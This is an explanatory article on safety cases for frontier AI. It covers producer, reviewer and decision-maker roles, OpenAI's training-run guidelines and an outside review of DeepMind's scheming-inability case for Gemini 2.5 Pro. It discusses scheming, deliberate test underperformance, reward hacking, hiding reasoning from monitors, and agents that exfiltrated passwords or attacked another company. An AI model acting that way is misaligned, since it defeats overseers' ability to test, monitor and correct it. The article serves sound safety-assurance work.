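# Safety cases for AI systems: who produces, reviews and decides, and what happens when a regulator does both

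## What a safety case is and who produces, reviews and decides

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context of use. Companies and regulators rely on safety cases to decide whether to go ahead with something major, such as licensing a nuclear plant, buying military equipment or releasing an AI model. Later authors usually borrow their wording from the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, which calls for a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular use and setting. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) quotes that standard and applies the idea to training AI systems as well as deploying them.

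Safety cases originated in Britain. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction in the nuclear industry to 1965. They spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on the older approach, under which an installation passed if it followed the design rules. Offshore oil and gas adopted them after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, which killed 167 people. The first of the official inquiry's 106 recommendations was that operators should have to submit a safety case to the regulator for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*).

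### The four parts

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) outlines what a safety case might contain for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. It divides a case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Researchers, governments and AI companies were already discussing such cases when the paper came out.

**Objectives** define what counts as safe enough. Buhl and colleagues sketch an illustrative objective under which risk becomes unacceptable once the yearly probability of an event with 1,000 or more deaths reaches one in ten million. Other industries often set two thresholds. Risks must not exceed the upper one, risks below the lower one need no further work, and for risks in between the operator must take every reasonable measure. An objective can also be a comparison, such as that a self-driving car is at least as safe as a human driver.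 Every objective has to concern an outcome. "We tested the system with the best available techniques" does not qualify, because a system can go through that process and still be dangerous.

**Arguments** break the objective into subclaims that together imply it, and show why the evidence is relevant to each one. **Evidence** supports the arguments and includes test results, reports from red teams (people who try to break the system or its safeguards), expert judgements, forecasts and records of how the company is run.

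**Scope** sets the conditions under which all this holds, including who can use the system, with which safeguards and for how long. In the same sketch, the scope allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, and the developer has to write a new case once the model improves by more than that.

A published example shows how the parts fit together. In 2025 Google DeepMind released a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, covering use inside the company. Simplified, it runs as follows:

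- **Claim:** Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend.
  - **Subclaim A:** To cause such harm, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, that is, knowledge of what it is and of the setting in which it runs.
  - **Subclaim B:** Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two.

If A and B are both true, the claim follows. DeepMind supported A with published literature and its own threat analysis, and B with evaluations on stand-in tasks. The test scores therefore bear only on B. If a model could do severe harm without exceptional stealth, a poor stealth score would prove very little, however carefully DeepMind had run the tests. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) concluded that DeepMind's support for the stealth requirement was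 closer to an intuitive analogy with human employees than to evidence.

AI safety cases sometimes omit the argument linking evidence to claims. Feakins and colleagues object to one template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence. A reader of such a case learns what the tests found but has to guess why the findings establish the claim.

### How it differs from neighbouring documents

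A test report contains results, which a producer may cite as evidence in a safety case. A checklist records which practices the developer followed. A developer publishes a system card, or model card, alongside a model to describe it and summarise its evaluations. The distinction between a system card and a safety case is less sharp. Buhl and colleagues think system cards arguably already make implicit arguments from inability. Turning a system card into a safety case would mean writing out the steps between "the model failed these tests" and "the model is safe enough to release", so that a reviewer could challenge them.

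A safety case concerns one system. People most easily confuse it with a safety framework, which is a developer's company-wide policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, describes such policies as protocols for keeping the risks of state-of-the-art models at an acceptable level. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers whole classes of models as defined in US and EU legislation.

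A developer can use a safety case to show that it followed its framework for a particular model, but Buhl and colleagues hold that it must also justify the framework by explaining why a model that stays below the capability thresholds is safe enough. If a company set a threshold too high, its staff could comply with the policy and still release a dangerous model, and only an argument about the threshold itself would expose the mistake. Writing safety cases also lets a company put broader commitments in its framework, such as "the safeguards must be sufficient", because it can use the safety case to argue that they are.

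DeepMind's outside reviewers read the safety case alongside the company's framework and the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, but could not tell whether the case had played any part in the decision to deploy the model or was exploratory research. This matters because a safety case is meant to inform a decision.

### From writer to decision

Buhl and colleagues describe three stages. The developer produces the safety case, an internal or external actor reviews it, and the people with authority over the system receive it and decide. Sometimes one actor both reviews the case and decides. Regulators in the nuclear and offshore industries do both, and operators need their approval before going ahead.

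*How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a later paper by AISI researchers Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, shows the same process with two return paths. The writer sends the case to a red team, which either approves it or rejects it with feedback. An approved case goes to the decision-maker, who can also approve it or reject it with feedback.

The return paths make rejection routine. A reviewer who can only say yes or no will hesitate to reject a nearly finished product. Sending the case back with a list of weak subclaims is much easier, and the writer can then run further tests, add a safeguard or claim less. But after several rounds the writer knows what the reviewer tends to accept, and may find it easier to improve the document than the system. Safety engineers call a case "paper safety" when it has become a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone had already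 decided.

Some developers have had a loop of this kind without using the name. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's framework, under which research or product teams review the risk that remains after mitigation, and a leadership team then asks for more testing, requires more mitigations or approves the release. Those options don't include outright refusal, though elsewhere the framework commits the company to stop development if it cannot mitigate a critical risk. The evaluators gave the company 75% for its decision procedures and wanted more detail on who decides and when.

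The decision can also be about whether to continue training a model. In September 2026, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledged that full safety cases remain an "aspirational north star".

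### Why three roles

The producer knows the system best because its engineers built the model, chose the training data and hold the test results. Outsiders can't easily match that knowledge, but the producer also has the most to gain from approval. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* identifies two resulting problems, conflicted incentives and confirmation bias. Confirmation bias affects honest authors too, because people whose task is to argue that a system is safe will mostly notice reasons to think so.

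A reviewer looks for errors in the safety case. They check whether the subclaims imply the objective and whether the evidence supports the subclaims, and they repeat some of the tests instead of trusting every result. The decision-maker, not the reviewer, decides whether the remaining risk is worth taking and is accountable for the outcome. The decision-maker may be a chief executive, a board or a regulator. Decision-makers seldom know the system in detail, so they need the case to learn under what conditions the system is safe, and the review to judge how far to believe the case.

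At many regulators, the reviewer also makes the decision. The argument for separating the roles is that the decision-maker faces lost revenue or political pressure for saying no, which can bias how they read the evidence. A separate reviewer records a finding before the decision, so a decision-maker who wants to proceed against it has to overrule it knowingly. Inside a single company the separation is always partial, because the writer, reviewer and decision-maker all work for the same organisation.

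### The burden of proof

Everyone involved starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the producer has to persuade them otherwise. A reviewer can therefore send the case back because of a gap in the argument, without having to show that the system will cause harm.

This standard is demanding for AI because much of the available evidence is that testers looked for a dangerous capability and did not find it. AISI points out that a failed search supports safety only if the producer can also argue that the search was good, for example that the red team was capable and had a real incentive to succeed. Feakins and colleagues go further and argue that AI developers call a system safe because they cannot find problems with it at deployment, while aerospace engineers can point to design decisions throughout development that reduced the chance of harm. A better red team would not fully meet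 that objection, because the developer would still lack a record of how safety shaped the design. A producer can compile that record only by keeping the safety case current from the start.

The burden can also shift to reviewers without anyone intending it. DeepMind's case was about "severe harm" but did not define the term, so the outside reviewers had to write a definition before they could test the objective. They settled on losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

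### Who fills each role

OpenAI's process in late 2026, for example, was wholly internal. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it moves to outside customers. An internal Safety Advisory Group may take part in the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

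OpenAI has also begun to bring in outsiders. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four organisations as embedded assessors, who work within the developer for a period with access to some internal models, data and staff. One of the four, Apollo Research, sets out its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Six people spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to align or control them. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's description of the assessments as "complementing our safety cases". The assessors therefore have a looser role than passing or rejecting a whole case, and OpenAI still makes the decision.

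Under Britain's offshore regime, one public body, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), both reviewed safety cases and decided whether to approve them. Hudson, writing from the HSE in *NEW SAFETY RULES CHALLENGE U.K. OPERATORS, REGULATORS*, explains that operators produce the case and the HSE assesses it, and that operating an installation without an HSE-approved case would be an offence after November 1995.

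The reviewer and the decision-maker can also be two different bodies outside the developer. Buhl and colleagues raise this option for AI, with either a third party examining the whole case and reporting to a regulator, or a new review body giving only advice at first.

| Arrangement | Producer | Reviewer | Decision-maker | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly internal | Developer's safety case team | Separate team in the same company | Company leadership or board | Stage-by-stage safety reviews at OpenAI |
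| Internal, with an outside reviewer | Developer | Outside organisation, usually alongside internal staff | Company leadership or board | Embedded assessors at OpenAI, who test selected claims |
| Regulator in both roles | Developer or operator | Regulator | The same regulator | UK offshore installations in the 1990s, as Hudson describes them |
| Separate review body and deciding authority | Developer or operator | Independent or advisory body | Regulator or other public authority | An option for AI in Buhl and colleagues |

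## How the developer produces the case

The developer writes the safety case, no matter who reviews it. Buhl and colleagues suggest giving the job to a designated safety case team. The team names the decision, fixes the scope, sets the objective, chooses an argument, gathers evidence, lists the known doubts and hands everything over. In practice it will return to earlier steps, for instance to narrow the scope when the evidence is weaker than it hoped.

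### Naming the decision

A developer might need a safety case to start or continue a training run, let its own staff use a model, open the model to customers, or publish its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let anyone run a copy). These decisions need different cases because different safeguards are in force. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on monitoring and sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) because it is less certain of the model's alignment, meaning whether the model reliably acts as its developers intend. Once the model has broader access, OpenAI relies more on alignment and system-level controls. If a team reused a training case to support a release, the central argument would depend on a sandbox that no longer contained the model.

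### Fixing the scope

The scope lists the users, safeguards, duration and later changes the case covers, and the uses it excludes. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the system is a network with one trillion parameters. Its developer trained it on web text using 10^26 computing operations, then tuned it with human feedback to be helpful, harmless and honest. Anyone with a free account can use it online, and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to a member of staff. The sketch makes one allowance for better prompting and software over the year and another for further training, which is measured against 10% of the computing power used in the first, main phase of training.

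The main choice is between a broad and a narrow scope. Frontier models do so many things for so many people that nobody can assess every risk scenario separately. A narrow scope, such as a single application, makes the argument easier but gives the developer less to sell. If the scope excludes medical diagnosis, for example, the developer may also have to explain what will stop people from asking for one.

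A scope most easily goes wrong in its assumptions. A team can assume that a safeguard resists jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions) and base its argument on that. Buhl and colleagues list this as a possible assumption, and elsewhere note that users have found refusal training easy to get round. Even if the reasoning is flawless, the argument may depend on an assumption that was false from the start.

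### Setting the objective

The objective in the sketch, a yearly chance below 10^-7 of an event that kills 1,000 or more people, is only an illustration. Buhl and colleagues don't claim that a case built on their sketch would be good enough, even for near-term systems.

Nobody could establish a number like that by watching the system run. If a system operates for *n* years without such an event, the usual 95% upper bound on the yearly probability is about 3/*n*, so a bound of 10^-7 would require about 30 million years without one. The developer has to calculate the number indirectly from estimates of how likely each step towards a disaster is, and those estimates will be far less certain than the final figure looks.

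Early AI cases will therefore probably use softer objectives. A team can state the objective in words ("no unacceptable risk in this setting"), restrict it to a few kinds of risk, or replace risk with a proxy such as a capability threshold. Proxies are easier to test, but the team must also justify the threshold. Buhl and colleagues expect objectives to move towards direct measures of risk as methods improve.

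In regulated industries, the regulator usually sets the objective. A developer that sets its own objective should do so before it sees the test results, because afterwards it can pick one the model already meets.

### Choosing the argument

Buhl and colleagues describe three broad ways to argue that a risk is acceptable, adapted from European railway regulation: estimate the risk directly, compare the system with another one, or show that it follows recognised guidelines. For direct estimates, they use four types of argument from earlier work by Clymer and colleagues. The last column below gives an obvious way each can fail.

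| Argument | Central claim | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause the harm even if it tried | The tests miss an ability, or the model gains it later |
| Control | Outside measures would stop the model from causing harm | The model or its users get round the measures |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause harm but reliably will not | The model behaves well only under test conditions |
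| Deference | Other AI systems have verified that the model will not cause harm | The verifying systems are mistaken or untrustworthy themselves |

The sketch uses an inability argument. The team defines capability "red lines" and argues that the model crosses none of them. Inability arguments have the best-developed methods, but they stop working once models become capable enough. OpenAI reached this point with cyberattacks in August 2026, when it determined that its Astra model might have critical capabilities. It then had to rely on safeguards because it could no longer assume the model was too weak.

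A team can combine several safeguards in one argument so that the argument still holds if one of them fails. OpenAI describes its protections this way, and says the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which its agents attacked an outside AI company, showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone. Multiple safeguards add less protection than they seem to if one weakness can defeat several of them. For example, monitoring works better when a model writes out its reasoning, including any intention to cheat. If the model leaves out such intentions, every monitor that relies on reading its reasoning becomes less effective.

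### Gathering the evidence

The evidence file in the sketch has five items: a report on how the team identified risks, the results of a consultation with named experts on where to draw the red lines, an evaluation report that includes the script for running the tests, a report by external red-teamers, and a forecast of how far later enhancements will raise the model's capabilities.

Capability tests support only half of an inability argument. The team must also show that the red lines are in the right place, using other sources such as threat modelling (working out step by step how someone could cause the harm) or human uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without the model. Buhl and colleagues, writing in 2024, consider all these methods early-stage but think they may be adequate for that year's models. They are much less hopeful about evidence for the other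 three arguments, because a more capable model might change its behaviour to pass a test.

Sometimes a developer has to gather evidence before it can decide. In August 2026 OpenAI put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it would first run smaller-scale training and evaluations to assess how the models behaved, validate its safeguards and establish more evidence of alignment. That evidence came early enough to affect the decision, but a team using it must also argue that a small run predicts a large one. OpenAI gives a reason to doubt this when it writes of "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

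This kind of evidence is expensive to produce. Help Net Security reports that stricter security standards for training environments brought significant costs and delays to OpenAI's research, and that expanded monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

### Listing the known doubts

In safety engineering, a defeater is a specific reason to doubt part of a case. It can apply to a claim (someone has found a jailbreak that beats the safeguard), an inference (the red lines omit a route to mass harm) or a piece of evidence (the model recognised the test). The team can answer a defeater with more evidence, change the system, claim less, or leave the doubt open and tell the decision-maker about it.

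Buhl and colleagues also want the developer to state its confidence in each claim and in the objective as a whole. The two can differ a lot. If an argument needs five independent claims to be true and the team is 95% sure of each, it should be only about 77% sure of the conclusion.

The people who wrote the argument tend to list the doubts they can already answer. One remedy is to ask somebody else for theirs. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi outlines OpenAI's guidelines for training runs, which call for dissents in the form of pre-mortems. In a pre-mortem, staff suppose the project has already failed and explain why.

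### Why start before training

Buhl and colleagues recommend sketching the argument while the system is still being designed, although most of these steps are possible with a finished model and teams under time pressure will be tempted to wait until then. The developer can use an early sketch to choose safeguards, find gaps that need research and keep records that it will want later. In the nuclear industry, the regulator commonly comments on early drafts.

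A developer worried that its model could help someone make a biological weapon can remove hazardous material from the data before training. After training, the model may already have learned that material, and the developer can add refusals and filters or pay to train again. Few companies will choose to pay for training twice, so the safety team will more likely look for an argument that fits the existing model and run the tests that argument needs. Every statement in the resulting case may be true, but writing it will not have changed the model.

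### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

DeepMind's 2025 case is an inability argument about scheming, the covert pursuit of unintended aims. It rests on two premises. The first is that severe harm from scheming would require both stealth (the ability to reason about oversight and get round it) and situational awareness. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. Together they imply that the model can't cause severe harm by scheming, so a critic has to dispute a premise. To support the second premise, DeepMind ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. It found no concerning level of either ability in the frontier models it tested.

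The second premise holds if the model falls short on either ability, so the awareness results could still support it if the stealth tests turned out to be flawed. The first premise has no such backup, and the outside reviewers found it weakly supported.

An inability argument needs tests that are easier than causing the actual harm, because a model that fails an easier version of a task will presumably fail the real one. Failing a test that is harder than real scheming, or merely different from it, would be little evidence that the model can't scheme.

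A scheming model would also have a motive to fail the test on purpose. It would first have to recognise the test and work out that a low score served its aims, which takes some of the awareness that DeepMind was measuring. Deliberate failure is therefore unlikely in a model well below the threshold, but harder to rule out as models approach it.

The argument is about what the trained model can do, so its strength does not depend on any steps DeepMind took during training to make scheming less likely.

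### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines start earlier, with reinforcement learning. They have three headings: technical safeguards, operational guidelines and investigations of misalignment incidents. The technical safeguards consist of alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

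**Alignment training** is meant to stop bad behaviour from developing. In reinforcement learning, a model sometimes earns its reward through a loophole, known as a reward hack, and each success trains it to look for more. OpenAI wants developers to clean their training datasets with AI agents and manual checks, and to adjust the automated graders to penalise models for exploiting the test environment. Developers should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which this blocks further progress. Graders should not see the model's written reasoning, because a model scored on its reasoning could learn to hide what a monitor would look for.

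**Containment** keeps the model inside its training environment. Developers should repeatedly use checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from frontier runs to attack their own sandboxes, the surrounding infrastructure, and every service the model could access during training, such as an internet cache. The guidelines also call for tamper-proof storage of the agents' transcripts, so that investigators can later trust them.

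**Monitoring** has to catch misaligned actions as they happen. OpenAI proposes a live system that misses very few of them (high recall) and can alert someone on call and pause the run before harm occurs. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, adds that the pause should be automatic if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. A developer should also be able to trace where it has used a misaligned model's output, for example to generate data or grade other models, so it can undo the effects.

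The guidelines make the senior managers who run the training responsible for the safety case, and several executives can veto a training run. IT之家 reports that OpenAI wants the safety case and any incident response to count in those managers' performance reviews. This gives the research side a reason to care about the case, but it could also lead managers to prefer one that appears to show no problems.

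The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and exclude both internal and external deployment. They also consist largely of practices, and a developer could follow them all without arguing that the remaining risk is low enough. thezvi calls the full version a good list to aspire to, but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about approaches that enumerate risks, and he would count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if something prevented it or the model gave up.

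Full safety cases remain a goal for OpenAI, which calls them its "north star". In September it was still working on a framework to codify the practices, and by November 2026 it listed safety cases among the new processes it had introduced.

### The objection from safety engineers

AI researchers often justify safety cases by pointing to their use in aviation or nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety assurance and law, argue that this justification works only if AI developers adopt the techniques as well as the name. In their view, a case assembled at deployment to explain why tests found nothing wrong is something different, and developers should describe it differently.

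In established practice, engineers identify hazards, assess and control the risks, and record what they did, from the start of development until they retire the system, and the safety case grows out of that work. Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that the AI literature contains little of this and mostly treats deployment as a separate decision. They also object to separate safety cases for different stages of a model's life, such as a "pretraining safety case", because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another.

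Several of their other criticisms concern particular borrowings:

- **Company culture.** They read one paper, by Hilton and colleagues, as implying that arguments about a developer's organisation and culture matter only for less capable systems. They suggest the reverse, since people have more need of a careful organisation when the system is powerful and opaque.
- **Fixed standards.** One proposal would turn successful safety case arguments into hard rules. Feakins and colleagues reply that flexibility was the reason for having safety cases.
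- **Risk cases.** Some AI authors want a reviewer to read a counter-argument, or risk case, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues point out that its inventors meant the risk case to replace the safety case, and that the UK Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it.

Buhl and colleagues had already described a safety case that begins during development and continues after release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this description but find it too brief. Buhl and colleagues also defend fixed rules, suggesting that regulators could use safety cases at the frontier to discover good practice, then write it into rules for later models of similar capability. This keeps the flexibility of safety cases for frontier models, where the least is known.

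A harder problem for the engineers' argument is that AI developers do not design a model's behaviour part by part. An aerospace engineer can explain why a component has the strength it has. An AI developer can say what data and rewards it used, but often cannot say why the model acts as it does. This limits how far a record of careful decisions can support a claim about behaviour. It does not excuse the lack of a record, because developers can document their choices of training data just as engineers document their choices of metal. The engineers therefore have the stronger argument on timing. OpenAI's guidelines partly address their concern by asking for documentation before a run continues, but a case confined to reinforcement learning is still one of the separate pieces to which Feakins and colleagues object.

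Another critic, Ryan Greenblatt, thinks that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development.

### What the reviewer should receive

A reviewer who receives only the written case can check its logic but has to take the evidence on trust. A developer can provide more, as OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with outside assessors show. thezvi quotes OpenAI as offering, depending on the assessment, model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and conversations with the staff responsible. One assessor, Transluce, is also due to receive safety case documentation and the evaluations it will examine. Each assessment covers only selected questions, so no single assessor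 receives everything.

Taken together with the components that Buhl and colleagues set out, a complete handover would contain:

- **The decision:** what the developer wants to do, when, and which manager answers for the case.
- **The scope:** the exact model version, safeguards, users, time limit, assumptions and excluded uses.
- **The objective:** the level of risk that counts as acceptable, who chose it and why.
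- **The argument:** every claim and the reasoning that connects it to the objective, with the team's confidence in each claim and in the whole.
- **The evidence:** methods, scripts and full results, including unfavourable ones, in enough detail for the reviewer to repeat selected tests.
- **The development record:** training data, changes made during training to correct behaviour, and the safety reasons behind the main design choices.
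- **Monitoring and incident records:** flagged behaviour, what the monitors missed, and what investigators found.
- **The doubts:** defeaters answered, defeaters still open, and dissents in the words of the people who raised them.
- **Access:** the model itself, its safeguards as they will run in use, computing power for independent tests, and staff who can answer questions.
- **Omissions:** anything the developer has withheld or not tested, with the reason.
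- **Update triggers:** the changes or events after which the developer must revise the case.

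## How a reviewer works through the case

The reviewer tries to break the argument in this file. They first establish which decision is at stake, check the scope and definitions, and read the case alone before discussing it. They then test the logic and list defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. Next, they trace routes to harm without using the producer's list, weigh the evidence and reproduce some of it. Finally, they write a counter-argument and report what the findings mean for the decision.

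The April 2026 outside review of DeepMind's scheming case shows most of these steps in practice. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, six people each worked on it about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. The team had expertise in safety assurance, AI governance, machine learning and AI evaluation, though some members had never worked on a safety case before. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the team worked from public documents.

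### The method: Assurance 2.0

The team used Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield, one of its six members, had developed with John Rushby. It builds on an older notation called Claims Argument Evidence, but is stricter about how claims, arguments and evidence are linked. Authors must explain why the subclaims are enough to support each claim and what each piece of evidence establishes. They can reuse a general pattern of argument, which the method calls a theory, but must show that its conditions hold in the new setting.

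The aim is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes the method's three views of a case: a positive view of why the conclusion holds, a negative view of what might defeat it, and a view of the remaining risk and doubt.

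Following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, the six reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the producer's confirmation bias. Such a review is deliberately one-sided, so a decision-maker should read it alongside the safety case, not instead of it.

### Which decision, and about what system

Evidence that is enough for a research paper can be far too little for a release, so the reviewer has to know what the case is for. Each member of the team reviewing DeepMind's case listed purposes the company might have had, and together they came up with 14, from supporting a deployment decision to heading off regulation. They couldn't tell which DeepMind intended, so they applied the standard for a deployment decision. If DeepMind meant the case as research, their findings show what it would still need to meet that standard.

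Next they checked the scope and found four gaps:

- **Severe harm.** In other work, DeepMind had left the threshold for society to decide. The reviewers replied that until society agrees on one, DeepMind has to say what scale of harm its case covers. They based their own definition on a UK government security scale and New York's RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety.
- **Internal deployment.** This could mean use by DeepMind's researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, including the people who maintain Search, Chrome and Android. An error in the second setting could reach billions of users.
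- **The system.** DeepMind did not say whether the claim covered the model alone or the model with its tools, memory and monitors. The reviewers drew their own diagram of a realistic internal system, with eleven components. DeepMind's tests examined one of them, the language model.
- **Duration.** DeepMind expected the case to hold for immediate successors within four months, but named no measurable condition that would end it sooner. The reviewers thought this especially risky because planning and situational awareness make a product more useful. The developer is therefore working to increase the very abilities whose absence the case relies on.

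They also compared the argument's diagram with the text around it. In the diagram, DeepMind claims that the model could not cause severe harm "even if it was misaligned", while the text argues only about harm through scheming. Someone who saw only the diagram would think the case covered far more than it does. DeepMind could easily fix this by rewriting the claim.

### Reading alone first

Each reviewer read the case alone and wrote down doubts before the group discussed it, because the first confident person to speak tends to determine what everyone else focuses on. Together, these notes included many of the problems that the structured work later spelled out, and the more experienced reviewers spotted more of them.

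Because the team had kept its first notes, it could reread them at the end, and it found several doubts it had never developed. One was whether DeepMind was making an inability argument at all. The company relied partly on human oversight to limit what the model could do, and that belongs in a control argument.

The reviewers also recommend deciding which parts of the case are weakest before reading which parts the developer thinks are weakest.

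### Testing the logic and listing defeaters

A reviewer tests the logic by assuming every subclaim is true and asking whether the conclusion follows, which requires no data. Two members each took one branch of DeepMind's argument, then criticised each other's work.

The argument is valid in form, but the reviewers objected to relying on a single missing ability, because the model's surroundings might make up for it. If an operator pastes a description of the company's network into the prompt, a model with poor situational awareness no longer has to work out the network for itself. They recommended arguing that the model lacks both abilities, which is harder to show but still holds if the model turns out to have one of them.

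The reviewers recorded each doubt as a defeater and labelled it with the claim it attacks, so that the producer can answer one at a time. Some examples, with the kind of answer each would need:

| Part of the case | Defeater | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | It covers all severe harm, but the argument is only about scheming | Narrow the claim |
| Need for the stealth of the most skilled humans | AI agents act faster than people and get more chances | Lower the threshold, or show that oversight of agents is stronger |
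| Strength of oversight | Staff may face more AI-written code than they can check | Measure how well staff and monitors perform under realistic pressure |
| Stealth tests | They mainly test the model without its tools and memory | Test the whole system, or claim less |
| Low test scores | The model may have held back on purpose | Show what was done to draw out its full ability |

The published list has 20 defeaters, or reasons to doubt the safety case. DeepMind had already named ten of them, which is to its credit, but it expected its case to hold despite them without estimating how much risk each one left or explaining why that risk was acceptable.

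### Tracing routes to harm

A producer designs its tests around the threats it has thought of. A reviewer who starts from the same list will probably miss the same threats, so the DeepMind team drew up its own. It described four kinds of route:

- A misaligned model quietly weakens safety tools, and a more capable successor takes advantage.
- Staff hand over so much work to AI that nobody understands the systems well enough to notice a fault.
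- A misaligned model does the damage directly.
- An employee gives a model too much access by mistake.

The employee's mistake is the route that poses the biggest problem for DeepMind's argument. In one scenario, a researcher tests an agent in a sandbox that they have mistakenly set up with a privileged account and an open internet connection. The agent collects passwords and sends them outside the company. The reviewers judged that the agent could do this without stealth or situational awareness, though both would help, so DeepMind's tests would not rule out this scenario even if they were completely accurate.

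Accidents of this sort would count directly against the broad claim in DeepMind's diagram, but if DeepMind restricted the claim to scheming, they would fall outside it and need a separate case. The reviewers also rated the plausibility of each route using judgement rather than incident data.

The team used this analysis to decide how demanding to be. It considered how bad the harm could be, how many people and systems were exposed, and whether anyone could stop the harm once it began. It concluded that the case needed the kind of rigour that carmakers and aircraft manufacturers apply to their most critical systems.

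### Do CrowdStrike and Knight Capital defeat the premise?

DeepMind's premise about stealth depends on the claim that humans under a company's default oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers looked for counterexamples and put forward two. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, someone with access to a privileged channel sent a bad change through it and the ordinary checks failed, so causing the harm took no exceptional skill at deception.

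Taken literally, the claim about people is false, because the CrowdStrike outage is a counterexample to "cannot". Its estimated loss exceeds the $1 billion threshold in the reviewers' own definition of severe harm. Knight Capital lost less than half that threshold, so its case shows how checks fail but does not count as severe harm under the definition.

DeepMind's argument, however, is about deliberate sabotage, and both incidents were accidents. A scheming model would have to find a disastrous change on purpose and get it approved without leaving a trail of failed attempts. Companies make enormous numbers of changes and very few end like CrowdStrike's, so a saboteur couldn't count on the same outcome. But a deliberate flaw can look exactly like an honest mistake, so a model may be able to avoid suspicion with much less skill than the best human deceivers have.

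The examples therefore refute the claim about people as DeepMind worded it, but only weaken the premise about scheming. They suggest that less stealth is necessary than DeepMind assumed, but don't show how much less. The reviewers say only that the examples cast doubt on the first claim and weaken the inference from it.

The appendix also mentions the Société Générale affair, in which a trader hid unauthorised positions from his bank. He meant to deceive, so a close study of his methods would test the premise better than either accident. A red team could provide a still better test by using a model with modest stealth to try to get harmful changes past DeepMind's own checks.

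### Weighing the evidence and repeating some of it

A test result supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. For a claim *C* and evidence *E*, the likelihood ratio P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not *C*) measures how much more likely. As an invented example, suppose a model without dangerous stealth fails a stealth test 95% of the time, and a model with it fails 60% of the time, because the test misses some kinds of stealth or the model holds back. The ratio is then about 1.6. A reviewer who was 50% confident that the model lacked dangerous stealth would be about 61% confident after seeing it fail.

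The DeepMind team used this reasoning but didn't assign probabilities, because they would have been too subjective and the tests overlapped. Instead, it graded the evidence in words, on a five-step scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. It found moderate confirmation that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly at the kinds of task DeepMind had set, and only weak confirmation that the model lacked the stealth or awareness that would matter in real use.

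The two people who did this formal weighing valued having to look at the evidence from several angles, but found that the outputs "were not directly useful". They recommend it only if there is time.

The reviewers learned more by looking at what each test measured. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness depended on whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests in all. They thought only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support to DeepMind's claim, one where the model had to cover its tracks and one where it had to get past an automated filter. In another stealth test, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35–56% of the time, which the reviewers counted as weak evidence against the claim.

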